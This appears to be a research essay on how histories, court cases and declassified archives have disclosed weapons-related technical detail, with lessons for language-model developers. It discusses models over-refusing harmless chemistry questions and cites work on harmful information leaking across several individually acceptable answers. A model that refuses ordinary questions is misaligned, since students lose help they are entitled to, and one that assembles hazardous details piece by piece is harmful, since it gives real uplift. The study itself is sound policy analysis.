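Suppose a firm lets its staff look up average salaries but not individual ones. The database won't give an average for fewer than five people. It reports that the ten people in one department earn $52,000 on average, and that the nine who have worked there for more than a year average $51,000. The rules allow both answers. But the ten salaries add up to $520,000 and the nine add up to $459,000, so the newest employee earns $61,000.

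If n people earn an average of A, and all but one of them earn an average of B, the remaining person's salary is nA − (n − 1)B. The formula works for a group of any size, so raising the minimum group size from five people to fifty would not prevent this calculation.

The designer could make the database refuse the second question because it has already answered the first. The database would then have to keep a record of earlier questions and refuse an ordinary question about long-serving staff. A colleague who already knows the other nine salaries could still work out the remaining one from the first average alone. Mosaic arguments concern the same situation, in which one government record completes what a reader already has.

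Rounding the averages works better. If the database rounds each average to the nearest thousand, either figure may be off by up to 500. The total for ten people may then be off by up to 5,000 and the total for nine by up to 4,500, so the newest employee could earn anything from about 51,500 to 70,500. Rounding to the nearest hundred would narrow the range to about 60,050 to 61,950. Coarser rounding protects the employee better but makes it harder for a manager to judge whether the department's pay is fair.

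The example also helps with the dispute over compilations. Neither average is secret, and either would be safe without the other. Banning reports that print both would achieve little, because staff could look them up separately, as Quist's argument about adversaries implies. Withholding one average would work only against people who do not already know it.

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that harmful information can leak across several individually acceptable answers, and that limiting the leakage makes a model less useful. Unlike database designers, developers have no formula for calculating exactly what a reader will infer from a page of history, so it is hard to decide how much detail to leave out.

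### What a model adds when it compiles

Quist's objection covers only plain compilations, and a model's explanation is seldom one. Quist treats a compilation differently if preparing it took expertise in the subject. The compiler may have picked out the reliable information from a larger body, as the editors of a technical handbook do. Or the compiler may have gathered everything relevant and commented on its accuracy, as the writer of a scientific review does. In both cases the compiler has added information, and officials should classify the result if any of the following is true:

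- The added information is secret in itself.
- The added information is secret because of its association with the existing information.
- The existing information is secret when someone associates it with the added information.

Suppose an inquest, a memoir and a newspaper report of the fictional factory explosion survive, and they disagree about how the workers cooled the product. To answer a student's question, a model may select the account that seems most reliable, put the events in order, reconcile the conflicting statements and explain why the cooling mattered. Selecting and reconciling are close to the expert judgement that Quist describes, and the explanation resembles a reviewer's comments.

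The effect of ordering is less clear. Quist regards an orderly arrangement as a mere convenience, as in the alphabetical directory, but the order itself can carry information. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a court let the government withhold a dated, sequential list of policy study titles, many of them unclassified. The government had argued that foreign analysts could learn from the list which issues worried the President and how the government reacted to events. The court left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. A model that puts the stages of an industrial process in their correct sequence may also add information that the scattered sources lacked.

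Reconciling the sources can be riskier than it looks. If the inquest and the memoir give different safe temperatures, a model might add that the inquest is correct. That remark contains no number and would be harmless alone, but a reader who has both figures learns from it which one to use. The student needed neither figure. The model may also trust the wrong source, and its confident tone could then mislead a reader who would otherwise have noticed the disagreement.

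A model also saves labour, and Quist's reasoning is less helpful on this point. Quist considered making an exception for compilations that take substantial effort to prepare, and noted that 15 person-years had served as a guideline in declassification decisions during the Manhattan Project. Governments keep some scientific data secret just to make an adversary spend resources on obtaining it. Quist still rejected the exception for compilations that need no expertise, partly because copyright and trade secret law mostly ignore the labour of compiling. But those laws are about who may profit from a piece of work, so they don't help in judging whether weeks of searching would discourage someone who wanted to cause harm.

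The argument that an adversary could compile the facts independently is persuasive when the adversary is a foreign government with trained analysts. But model developers also worry about amateurs, and a finished compilation might make up for skills that amateurs lack.

Pozen's criticism applies to developers as much as to government agencies. Almost any fact about chemistry or engineering could be part of some dangerous mosaic, and a model that withheld every such fact would refuse to answer many of the questions students ask. Section 1.7(e) suggests a stricter test. Before developers train a model to withhold a combination of harmless facts, they should be able to say what the combination reveals that the separate facts do not, and what harm that could do.

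If a combination meets this test, the model can apply the keystone principle instead of refusing the whole subject. It can leave out one key piece, which in an account of an accident will often be a parameter such as a temperature, and tell the rest of the story. A developer usually can't keep that piece secret the way a government can keep its own, because it has already been published, for example in an inquest. Leaving it out therefore only helps against readers who would not have found it there.

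## Cases in which histories and archives disclosed technical detail

In four well-documented American cases, people argued that a history or an archive had revealed too much about how to make weapons. The cases involved an official book, a magazine article, old government reports on public sale, and captured documents on a website. Each publisher had a legitimate purpose, and the dispute was about the technical detail included with the history or argument.

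### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department released an official history of the Manhattan Project that became known as the Smyth Report. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote it. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had asked for it in the spring of 1944.

Two groups with opposite aims wanted the report. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that some officials thought citizens needed the facts to understand how atomic bombs had changed world politics. Those in charge of secrecy thought that too many people knew about the project for complete silence to last, and that an official account would limit what anyone else could reveal. Groves also asked Smyth to name more of the people involved because, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *Los Alamos and the Smyth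 Report*, he feared that scientists without public credit might give away secrets while claiming it.

Smyth followed a written rule for what to disclose. The criteria were whether a fact was important for understanding the project or useful to scientists, whether competent scientists already knew it or could guess it, and whether it had any real bearing on making bombs. The rule also made allowance for facts that about 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover within a year. That condition was an early test of uplift because it depended on what readers could have found out without the report. Later officials also considered how much outsiders already knew, and a comparison of declassification criteria hosted by FAS shows versions of this test from 1945 to the early 1990s.

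Smyth first wrote a nearly complete account and then cut it down. In April 1945 he told J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, that reviewers wanted to remove the engineering of the weapon, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, but had no objection to the basic nuclear physics. Groves's scientific adviser then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. Wellerstein notes that one production site used a fifth of the project's resources but got only two paragraphs in the published report.

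Critics still thought the report revealed too much. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Groves had guarded the details more closely than the overall picture, including which production methods had worked. The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt later argued that this picture was invaluable to any country starting out, because it showed which lines of research could succeed. In Bostrom's terms, the rule dealt better with data hazards than with idea hazards. But Goldschmidt thought publishing the report had been wise on balance, since total silence would have led to leaks.

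The Soviet Union translated the Smyth Report, printed about 30,000 copies and consulted it when its own project met obstacles. It is unclear how much time this saved. Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how far other countries had relied on American publications or on spies. He believed that neither had mattered as much as the knowledge that a bomb would work, which everyone had after Hiroshima. He added that the Soviet Union had quickly built a hydrogen bomb although the United States had released no official information about one. Smyth had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to test because spies had also passed on secret designs.

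### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with about 40,000 readers, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of decisions about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department considered parts of the article Restricted Data, and therefore "born secret", and the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

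The government argued that public information can become dangerous once someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it. It also argued that nobody had published the core of the article before. Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote in a sworn statement that the article's main concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them.

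The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same facts, and that other countries already had them or could get them. It argued that the government was trying to censor the press in peacetime on the basis of conjecture. A physicist at a government laboratory supported the magazine, saying that any competent colleague could work out the contents from published material.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), trial judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in Morland's article that he could not find in public sources. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to recognise which ones mattered and to make the right guesses. This resembles Quist's view that a compiler adds information to existing facts by selecting and interpreting them.

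Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, since building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. As for the magazine's political aims, he saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" for an informed debate.

Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, which people could later repair, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. His proposal for mediation failed, and his injunction against publishing the disputed technical passages took effect. His comparison is weak because it depends on how likely the worse outcome is, and he gave no estimate. If the feared harm is large enough, the same argument could justify suppressing almost any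 technical publication.

During the injunction, which lasted about six months, other people made similar information public. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the shelves of a government laboratory's library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In June, Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and he refused to lift the injunction.

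Scientists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that the government's court papers had tacitly confirmed that Morland was largely right. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to another senator about what he had worked out from public sources. A Wisconsin newspaper printed Hansen's letter on 16 September.

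The government dropped its case because an order against one magazine no longer served a purpose. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on 1 October 1979, so no higher court decided whether the government could lawfully stop such an article. *The Progressive* published its article in November.

Later commentators have found little sign of the harm that the government predicted. *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, in Steven Aftergood's Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Secrecy News*, listed the case among several disclosures that had "supposedly compromised the secret of the Bomb". It is disputed whether any other country has built a working hydrogen bomb since 1979, and even if one has, it may not have used the article. This is only weak evidence that Warren was wrong, because he feared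 that the article would save some country time, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a secret weapons programme has saved time.

### Biological-weapons reports on public sale

In January 2002 the *New York Times* reported that US federal agencies were routinely selling historians and other researchers hundreds of declassified documents about making biological weapons. The documents described work from a programme that the United States had ended in 1969. The report appeared months after anthrax sent through the post had killed five people.

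HeraldNet's *Germ documents debated* reported that Harry Dangerfield, a retired Army colonel, was preparing a report for the military that would call for reclassifying more than 200 of the documents, which he called cookbooks. John Marburger, the White House science adviser, replied that they reflected an almost 50-year-old picture of biology and that it was not clear how useful they were.

Secrecy News' *Do Declassified Bioweapon Documents Pose a Threat?* (2002) called it misleading to compare the documents to cookbooks, because making biological weapons also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a written report cannot fully convey. George Smith, a microbiologist, told the newsletter that nobody could judge the danger from the documents' titles alone. Ronald Atlas, the president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, opposed public how-to manuals but wanted the government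 to release information that could also protect public health.

The presidential order then in force barred officials from reclassifying information they had officially released, so the administration withdrew the documents from public access instead. By mid-February it had withdrawn more than 6,600 technical reports on chemical and biological weapons for review, according to Secrecy News' *Secrecy and Science* (2002). The administration also asked scientific societies to limit what they published. People could still request the withdrawn reports under the Freedom of Information Act, though a former head of ISOO expected delays, according to Neowin's *W.House Withdraws Documents on Germ Warfare*.

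Aftergood wrote in 2006 that removing the documents had probably been prudent, but that the episode had also led to ever wider controls on unclassified information. FAS relayed the account of a historical researcher affected by these controls. She asked for ten years of files on the American biological programme, and archivists brought 16 cartons in which a withdrawal notice had replaced every file. It is unlikely that every file contained a hazardous detail, so officials had probably withdrawn them by subject without judging each one.

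### The captured Iraqi documents

In March 2006 the office of John Negroponte, the US Director of National Intelligence, began posting documents American forces had captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress had urged the administration to do so. *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006) reports that these Republicans thought access to papers from 48,000 boxes could help the public understand the danger Saddam Hussein had posed. Officials had reviewed the posted documents and cleared them for release, but had not determined whether they were accurate or authentic.

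The first known complaint came within weeks. According to Kerr's *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*, the head of the United Nations inspectors for Iraq told American officials in April that one document contained instructions for making chemical weapons. Officials removed it about a week later. The inspectors knew the document because Iraq had given them the same one after the 1991 Gulf War. Officials in Washington may not have had this knowledge, and a reviewer who knows only that a document is old and foreign can easily miss hazardous detail that a specialist would recognise at once.

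In October, scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained about nuclear information on the site. Officials quickly removed two documents but left the rest of the site open. On 2 November, after the *New York Times* asked about the complaints, Negroponte's office suspended the whole site for a review.

Accounts differ on the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* (Cornwell, 2006) reported that the agency had complained. Later that month, an IAEA official told Kerr that inspectors had raised the matter internally but had not yet warned the United States when the *Times* article appeared. Kerr's account is probably more reliable because it came directly from the agency.

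Aftergood thought that the *Times* had exaggerated the danger. In his view, the basics of building a nuclear weapon had long been public, and countries such as North Korea were making progress without the Iraqi papers, but he accepted that some real secrets remained. His argument is strong against the claim that the site revealed how nuclear weapons work in general, but weaker for engineering details, which can be useful even to a reader who already understands the principles.

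### What writers have chosen to leave out

Historians and other writers have also withheld technical detail on their own judgement. Smyth did so before the official cuts. In February 1945 he sent Oppenheimer a draft of the chapter on Los Alamos and told him that he had omitted "nearly all numerical values for constants". He had planned to include them, but decided that they would add little to the report's usefulness and might force him to revise it completely before publication.

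Smyth therefore left out parameters but kept the account of events, causes and mechanisms. He told readers in the preface that secrecy had affected the report and that he had left out many interesting developments, so they knew the account was incomplete but not which omissions mattered most.

The later official cuts affected the history more. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, argues that the Smyth report misled the public by presenting the bomb as the work of physicists, when much of the difficulty lay in chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, replied in a letter that the report was accurate and merely showed where the government had drawn the line on secrecy. Both can be right, since a history can contain only true statements and still give a false impression of who did the work. For years chemists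 and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters about being left out. The distortion came from removing whole fields rather than from omitting numbers, and the report could have credited the chemists without describing their methods.

A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the physics behind the Smyth Report and turned their notes into a book. Mark Goodman, whose father belonged to the group, recounted in another letter about Graham's article that security concerns delayed the book from 1946 to 1948. Nobody formally censored the group, but someone persuaded them to drop one especially sensitive topic, and they published the rest.

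Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, published a memoir in 2015. History News Network's *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* reports that Energy Department reviewers had asked for substantial cuts. Ford published without satisfying them, but said that he had "bent every effort to avoid revealing any information that is still secret". The department did not try to block the book. Ford was well qualified to judge whether a passage would help someone build a bomb, but the law leaves it to the department to decide what counts as Restricted Data.

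The Federation of American Scientists has long campaigned against excessive secrecy, but Aftergood wrote that it does not publish detailed blueprints of working nuclear weapons, even though people can find such records in the public domain. The federation evidently does not regard earlier publication as a sufficient reason to repeat something, whereas the working hypothesis behind SafeSci is that it is sufficient.

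### Need, withdrawal and attention

Readers could have followed the history in all four cases without most of the disputed detail. Smyth described the secrets he had withheld as "of enormous value to men trying to build atomic weapons" but of little importance for understanding the project as a whole. A citizen judging whether Iraq had once pursued nuclear weapons needed evidence that the work took place, not its technical results. Historians of the biological programme have a stronger claim to detail, because they may need to check what its scientists achieved.

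*The Progressive* is the hardest case. Warren was probably right that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical passages. But Morland was also arguing that the information was no longer secret, and reconstructing it from public sources was the most direct way to prove that. The magazine might have made the same point by showing the full article to independent experts and publishing only their conclusion, but readers would then have had to trust the experts.

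Writers can leave out detail more easily than archivists can remove it from existing records. Smyth could drop a number and keep the sentence around it. An archivist with an old technical report has to black out passages or withhold the document, and when thousands of reports need checking, withholding them all is quickest. A language model writes a new answer each time, so its position is closer to Smyth's than to the archivist's.

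Efforts to withdraw or block technical information had limited success. The War Department's edition of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about a technical problem at a production plant, and officials had it removed from the edition that Princeton University Press published a month later. In 1948, the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence word for word in the Russian translation. The injunction against *The Progressive* delayed one article but did not stop other people from publishing similar information. Visitors had seven and a half months to copy material from the Iraqi website before it closed, and copies of the biological reports had already been sold when they were withdrawn.

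Withdrawal may still stop people who would not have looked very hard. Gerald Epstein, an American policy analyst, argued around the time of the 2002 withdrawals that controls could not reliably stop a sophisticated adversary with time and money. But he thought making the attempt harder could be valuable, because not everyone who considers making a biological weapon is sophisticated, patient or rich. Withdrawing a document may do little to keep its contents out of language models' answers, however, because a developer may already have copied it into training data.

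Government objections sometimes drew attention to the material. The lawsuit made Morland's article, published in a small magazine, national news, and the government's court papers helped readers judge whether he was right. The Energy Department's "no comment" policy is meant to prevent this kind of confirmation. In 2015, press coverage of the dispute over Ford's memoir made it the top seller in several Amazon categories. It is less clear whether deleting a sentence from the Smyth Report drew attention to it. The Russian translators had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion may have shown them that the sentence mattered, but they may simply have been thorough.

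Quieter objections seem to have attracted less attention. In April 2006, officials removed the chemical-weapons document but left the rest of the Iraqi website open, and the Pennsylvania physicists dropped their sensitive topic without a court case. These examples suggest that a public dispute attracts readers more than removing or leaving out the material does.

Even so, a few cases cannot show how often these outcomes occur. If an editor quietly removes a figure before publication, there is usually no dispute to report, so successful omissions are largely missing from the record. Harm can also go unrecorded, because someone who used a published detail to build a weapon has reason to hide it. Historians also cannot observe what would have happened if officials had released less or objected more quietly.

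The four cases are also a narrow selection. All are American, three involve nuclear weapons, and people remember them partly because journalists covered the arguments.

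## How reliably human reviewers find sensitive detail in old records

The US government has also looked systematically for mistakes in its own releases. From 1999 the Energy Department searched about 200 million pages of declassified records at the National Archives for nuclear secrets that other agencies had missed. In 2006 ISOO looked for the opposite mistake, harmless records that agencies had withdrawn from public access.

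Most classified records become public when they are 25 years old. As they approach that age, a declassification reviewer looks for reasons to protect some of them for longer. The reviewer uses a guide to what the government may still protect while reading through a box of papers, and can release a document, withhold all or part of it, or refer it to another agency whose information it seems to contain. At the National Archives, reviewers wrap a paper strip, called a tab, around each document they want to withhold. Archivists then remove the document and leave a withdrawal notice in its place.

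A State Department reviewer may have to notice that one paragraph in a diplomatic file matters only to the Air Force. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that most later searches for wrongly released records began at least partly because reviewers had not recognised other agencies' secrets. Other mistakes came from ambiguous labels. In one collection of 55 boxes, "D" on a tab could mean "deny" or "declassified", and "R" could mean "release" or "refer". Some records that the agencies meant to withhold went onto the open shelves, and some that they meant to release were kept off them.

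### The 1998 law on inadvertent releases

A 1995 presidential order set the 25-year rule, and agencies declassified more than a billion pages over the next ten years. In October 1998 Congress passed a law to prevent nuclear secrets from being released with the other records. The law concerns inadvertent release, the publication of classified information by mistake, usually inside records that agencies have declassified in bulk.

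The law covers Restricted Data (the "born secret" category) and Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the armed forces stored them and how many they had. Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified.

Agencies had to check records page by page before declassifying them, unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain either category. The Energy Department and the head of the National Archives had to write a plan that defined "highly unlikely", provided for training and supervision, and explained how much automated tools would help. The Secretary of Energy also had to report inadvertent releases to Congress.

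These requirements still stand in the U.S. Code's *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, as updated in April 2026. In December 2025, Congress moved the law into the part of the code on the armed forces. The Secretary must now report in every even-numbered year on releases discovered in the previous two years. The U.S. Code (2015) also required summaries of how well agencies were following the plan, but the current text does not. The reports due since 2010 do not seem to be public, and the newest figures outsiders can readily check date from May 2007.

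### What the Energy Department's audits found

The first audit, which the Department of Energy (1999) reported to Congress, covered about 948,000 pages and found nuclear secrets in documents totalling roughly 14,890 pages. Later reports counted the classified pages separately from the rest of each document, and their results varied widely. The table compares four of these later reports: the *Fourth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (Department of Energy, 2001); the twenty-first; the twenty-second, as summarised in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006); and the *Twenty-Fifth Report* (Department of Energy, 2007).

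| Report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Found per 10,000 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (August 2001) | 28 million | 60 | 0.02 |
| Twenty-first (May 2006) | 2,591,400 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Twenty-second (August 2006) | over 465,000 | 736 | about 16 |
| Twenty-fifth (May 2007) | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 3.0 |

The highest rate is more than 700 times the lowest, mainly because nuclear secrets cluster in certain files and the department did not choose files at random. Changes in how carefully reviewers worked between May and August 2006 could not explain so large a difference. All 1,193 pages in the twenty-fifth report came from seven file series, and one series accounted for 526 of them. In the fourth report, two documents accounted for 28 of the 60 pages. By then the department had decided to survey the open shelves for the series most at risk and examine those in detail, so a later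 batch could be small and still contain many secrets.

The page counts are also less exact than they look. For the twenty-first audit, which covered microfilm, the department assumed 2,100 pages per reel. The total of 2,591,400 pages is exactly 1,234 times 2,100, so the department probably counted reels rather than pages.

According to William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, the department had spent nearly $22 million examining 204 million pages by 2006, or around $3,300 for each classified page it found. These figures imply that it found about 6,700 classified pages across the whole programme, an average of roughly one in every 30,000 examined.

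These figures don't show how often reviewers missed secret pages, because the public reports don't give the total number of secret pages the reviewers read, including those they correctly held back. If reviewers missed 60 secret pages, their error rate would be about 0.1 per cent if they had caught 60,000 others, but half if they had caught only 60. Some of the released pages had no reviewer, since the Energy Department told ISOO that other agencies had declassified some collections in bulk without reading them. The auditors may also have missed some secret pages.

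Of the 832 missed documents covered by the fourth, twenty-first and twenty-fifth reports and the Department of Energy's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001), 550 had missing or incorrect markings. The department thought this might have contributed to their release. However, the first audit found that even properly marked nuclear secrets had reached the open shelves.

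### What the released pages contained

Most of the pages in the larger finds were Formerly Restricted Data, including 760 of the 840 in the third report and 854 of the 1,193 in the twenty-fifth. Aftergood (2006), in *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info*, wrote that the most common type of release in the nineteenth report, as in the past, concerned the locations of historical weapons depots. Design information was less common. The twenty-first report was an exception, since eight of its nine pages were Restricted Data, but seven of those concerned naval propulsion rather than weapons.

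The location of a weapons depot that closed decades ago does not help anyone build a weapon. Its release might embarrass a country that had secretly hosted the weapons, and the government has a legitimate interest in avoiding that. A page of design information could be hazardous even if the weapon is obsolete. The audits count each as one classified page, so 100 pages about depots look far worse than one page about a design. To assess how much danger the releases created, someone would need to rank the pages by what a reader could do with them, but the unclassified reports only list types of information.

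Aftergood thought the department was trying to eliminate a risk it should have managed. After the twenty-first report, FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) described nine pages in more than 2.5 million as a "vanishingly small error rate". Yet the programme seemed to rest on "absolute risk avoidance", in which no release was acceptable, however old or harmless the information. The searches also kept historians from using the records. To remove those nine pages, archivists withdrew seven reels of microfilm, equivalent to about 14,700 pages, and one glass slide. ISOO wrote that nobody had expected "zero defects" when the government introduced automatic declassification.

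The department's case for the search was strongest for design information. Early weapons are simpler than modern ones, so a country seeking its first weapon would find their designs the easiest to use. Official papers are also more valuable than other sources because they can confirm what a foreign government has only guessed. The department also argued that details that are harmless separately could reveal sensitive information when combined. If a single page could save a hostile programme years of work, even a very low error rate among reviewers would not be reassuring.

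The first report described compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the secret information, which concerned the deployment of weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. The Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) found no direct evidence of use, although the documents had been public for one to four years. These findings are weak evidence about weapons programmes, the readers who worried the department most, because unlike historians they do not usually cite the documents they use.

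Burr's position was a reasonable compromise. He found the effort to retrieve design information understandable, but thought better guidelines would have let the department focus on sensitive material instead of impounding documents with little or no sensitivity.

### Records that agencies wrongly withdrew

ISOO's 2006 audit began after Matthew Aid, a researcher, complained that agencies were removing historical records from the open shelves. ISOO found that ten separate efforts since 1995 had withdrawn at least 25,315 records. The auditors sampled 1,353 of them. They called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the information clearly still met the standard for secrecy, and inappropriate if none did or if the agency had broken the rules on reclassifying. They judged 64 per cent appropriate, 24 per cent inappropriate and 12 per cent questionable, but the results differed greatly between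 efforts.

| Effort | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after documents appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

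The 24 per cent figure overstates the typical error because ISOO sampled the small efforts more heavily than the Air Force's large one. Weighted by the number of records withdrawn, the results for these five efforts are about 71 per cent appropriate, 17 per cent questionable and 12 per cent inappropriate. All the emergency agency's sampled withdrawals counted as inappropriate because it had already released the records properly and the rules at the time forbade it to reclassify them, whatever they contained. Even the weighted shares are rough, since the auditors were short of time and often had to use whichever boxes they could find.

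The CIA deliberately withdrew some harmless records along with secret ones so that nobody could tell which ones mattered. The agency had earlier reviewed about half of these records and proposed to release 32 per cent of that half in full, but it withheld them all. In other cases reviewers reacted to superficial signs, withdrawing some records because they contained the word "intelligence", even though they didn't mention the CIA.

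Many withdrawals that ISOO considered appropriate had little to do with danger. A significant number of the CIA's records qualified for withdrawal only because an official's name appeared on the distribution list. These documents were otherwise unclassified and often about 50 years old. ISOO criticised agencies for frequently withdrawing records because they could keep them secret, without considering whether they should. It also warned that withdrawing an old record could draw attention to it when nobody would otherwise have connected it with current security interests.

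Experts could reach very different results from the same files. ISOO approved 98 per cent of the Kennedy Library withdrawals it sampled, yet by then the library had reopened 52 per cent of all its withdrawn records to the public, in whole or in part, and permanently withheld 5 per cent, with the rest awaiting decisions. ISOO was probably judging whether the library's archivists were right to refer records beyond their own authority, while the agencies that owned the information decided whether it still needed protection.

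The audit shows that a second review, which agencies intended as a correction, can introduce many new errors. FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as a snapshot of secrecy decisions throughout the government, which the evidence doesn't support. Agencies had singled out the audited records as suspicious after their release, so these records were not typical of classified documents.

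### Appeals and repeated reviews

A person whose declassification request is refused by an agency can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from several departments. The panel often releases information that the agency withheld. From 1996 to the 2015 fiscal year, it reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). In 2012 it fully upheld the agencies' decisions on 8 per cent of 163 documents, Secrecy News reported. In the 2019 fiscal year it upheld the decisions on 41 of 88 documents, or 47 per cent (ISCAP, 2019). In 2024, by the Information Security Oversight Office's count, it upheld the decisions on 7 of 33 documents, released 20 in full and released 6 in part.

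These reversals do not show that agencies are wrong about most of the documents they withhold, because people appeal when they expect to win or care a great deal about a document. LLRX's *Unlocking History* found that a small core of researchers and historians had filed most of the appeals. Some refusals may also have been defensible at first but no longer so by the time the panel ruled. One case decided in 2024, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had been waiting since 2014. About 1,200 appeals were still pending. In August 2026 ISOO's director signed new procedures for the panel, which ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) described as reforms that had long been called for.

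Reviews of the same document can reach different conclusions about what is sensitive. The National Security Archive (2019) published a memo on whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide. The government had released the memo in full in 2001, but in 2003 a State Department reviewer removed the last paragraph on national security grounds. In 2007 another restored that paragraph but removed a passage on the first page for a reason unrelated to national security. In 2012 a presidential library restored the first-page passage and removed the last paragraph again. In another case, one White House official reviewed a message twice within weeks and deleted different parts, each time judging that releasing the deleted text could cause serious damage to national security.

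Reviewers also censor what their own government has already published. Unredacted's *Declassification at the Pentagon II* (2020) describes a 1969 military memo that the appeals panel released in full in 2009 but Pentagon reviewers later withheld almost entirely. In 2003, reviewers deleted the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet's favourite drink from a biographical note on him, four years after the full version had been released.

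Critics of secrecy collected these examples because they were embarrassing, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers disagree. The government could measure that by having several reviewers judge the same sample of documents without seeing one another's decisions.

### Trials of machine-assisted review

The State Department's attempt to automate part of its reviewing produced better figures. Its reviewers must check the cables, or official messages, that American diplomats sent 25 years earlier. They read over 100,000 a year and expect to have to read more than 650,000 a year by 2030. In October 2022 the department began training a program on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The program gives each new cable a score from near 0, if it resembles cables that reviewers released, to near 1, if it resembles cables they withheld. People review the cables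 that score in between.

The department first tested the program on more than 78,000 cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed. Government Executive (2023) quoted an official who put its agreement with the human reviewers at around 96 per cent. Jeffery Charlston, who was in charge of the reviews, reported in Perspectives on History (2023) that the program matched the human reviewers in 99.29 per cent of its decisions to release a cable and 81.43 per cent of its decisions to withhold one. The department had designed the program to err on the side of withholding.

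*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes the department's use of the program on 121,536 cables from 1998. At first the program was confident about 61 per cent of them. Reviewers agreed with 99.9 per cent of the releases they sampled and 86.9 per cent of the decisions to withhold. After the department retrained the program on these checks, it was confident about more than 91 per cent of the cables. In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5 per cent of its releases but only 58.1 per cent of its decisions to withhold. The team had expected them to agree with 85 per cent of the decisions to withhold.

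The department had predicted a level of agreement and investigated when the result fell far short. It found that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, and the problem went away once the department explained the policy to them again. The program had not become worse, but anyone who treated the reviewers' answers as the truth would have blamed it for their mistake.

The high agreement on releases partly reflects how few cables the department withheld. It eventually released 98 per cent of the 1998 cables as far as its own information was concerned, so a program that released every cable unread would have matched the final decisions 98 per cent of the time. In the second check, reviewers would have withheld about 0.5 per cent of the cables that the program wanted to release. Across all of its roughly 110,000 releases, that share would be about 550 cables, compared with about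 2,400 that the department withheld in total. The true number could easily be half or nearly double that, since the sample contained only about ten such disagreements and the reviewers may have been wrong about some of them.

The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the program had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the number people had to read by 80 per cent. People continued to check its work. Dent's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (September 2026) reports on wider plans to use AI for freedom-of-information requests and raises the concern that agencies might withhold even more. That could happen if agencies copied the State Department's cautious settings but not its rule that a person must confirm every decision to withhold.

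These trials tested whether a program could imitate officials' decisions about diplomatic secrets, not whether it could find hazardous detail. Renato Rocha Souza and colleagues studied nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and associated secrecy with subjects such as international negotiations and military operations, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Automatically Identifying Government Secrets*. A program trained on such decisions could recognise delicate negotiations very well and still overlook a dangerous figure in a dull technical annex.

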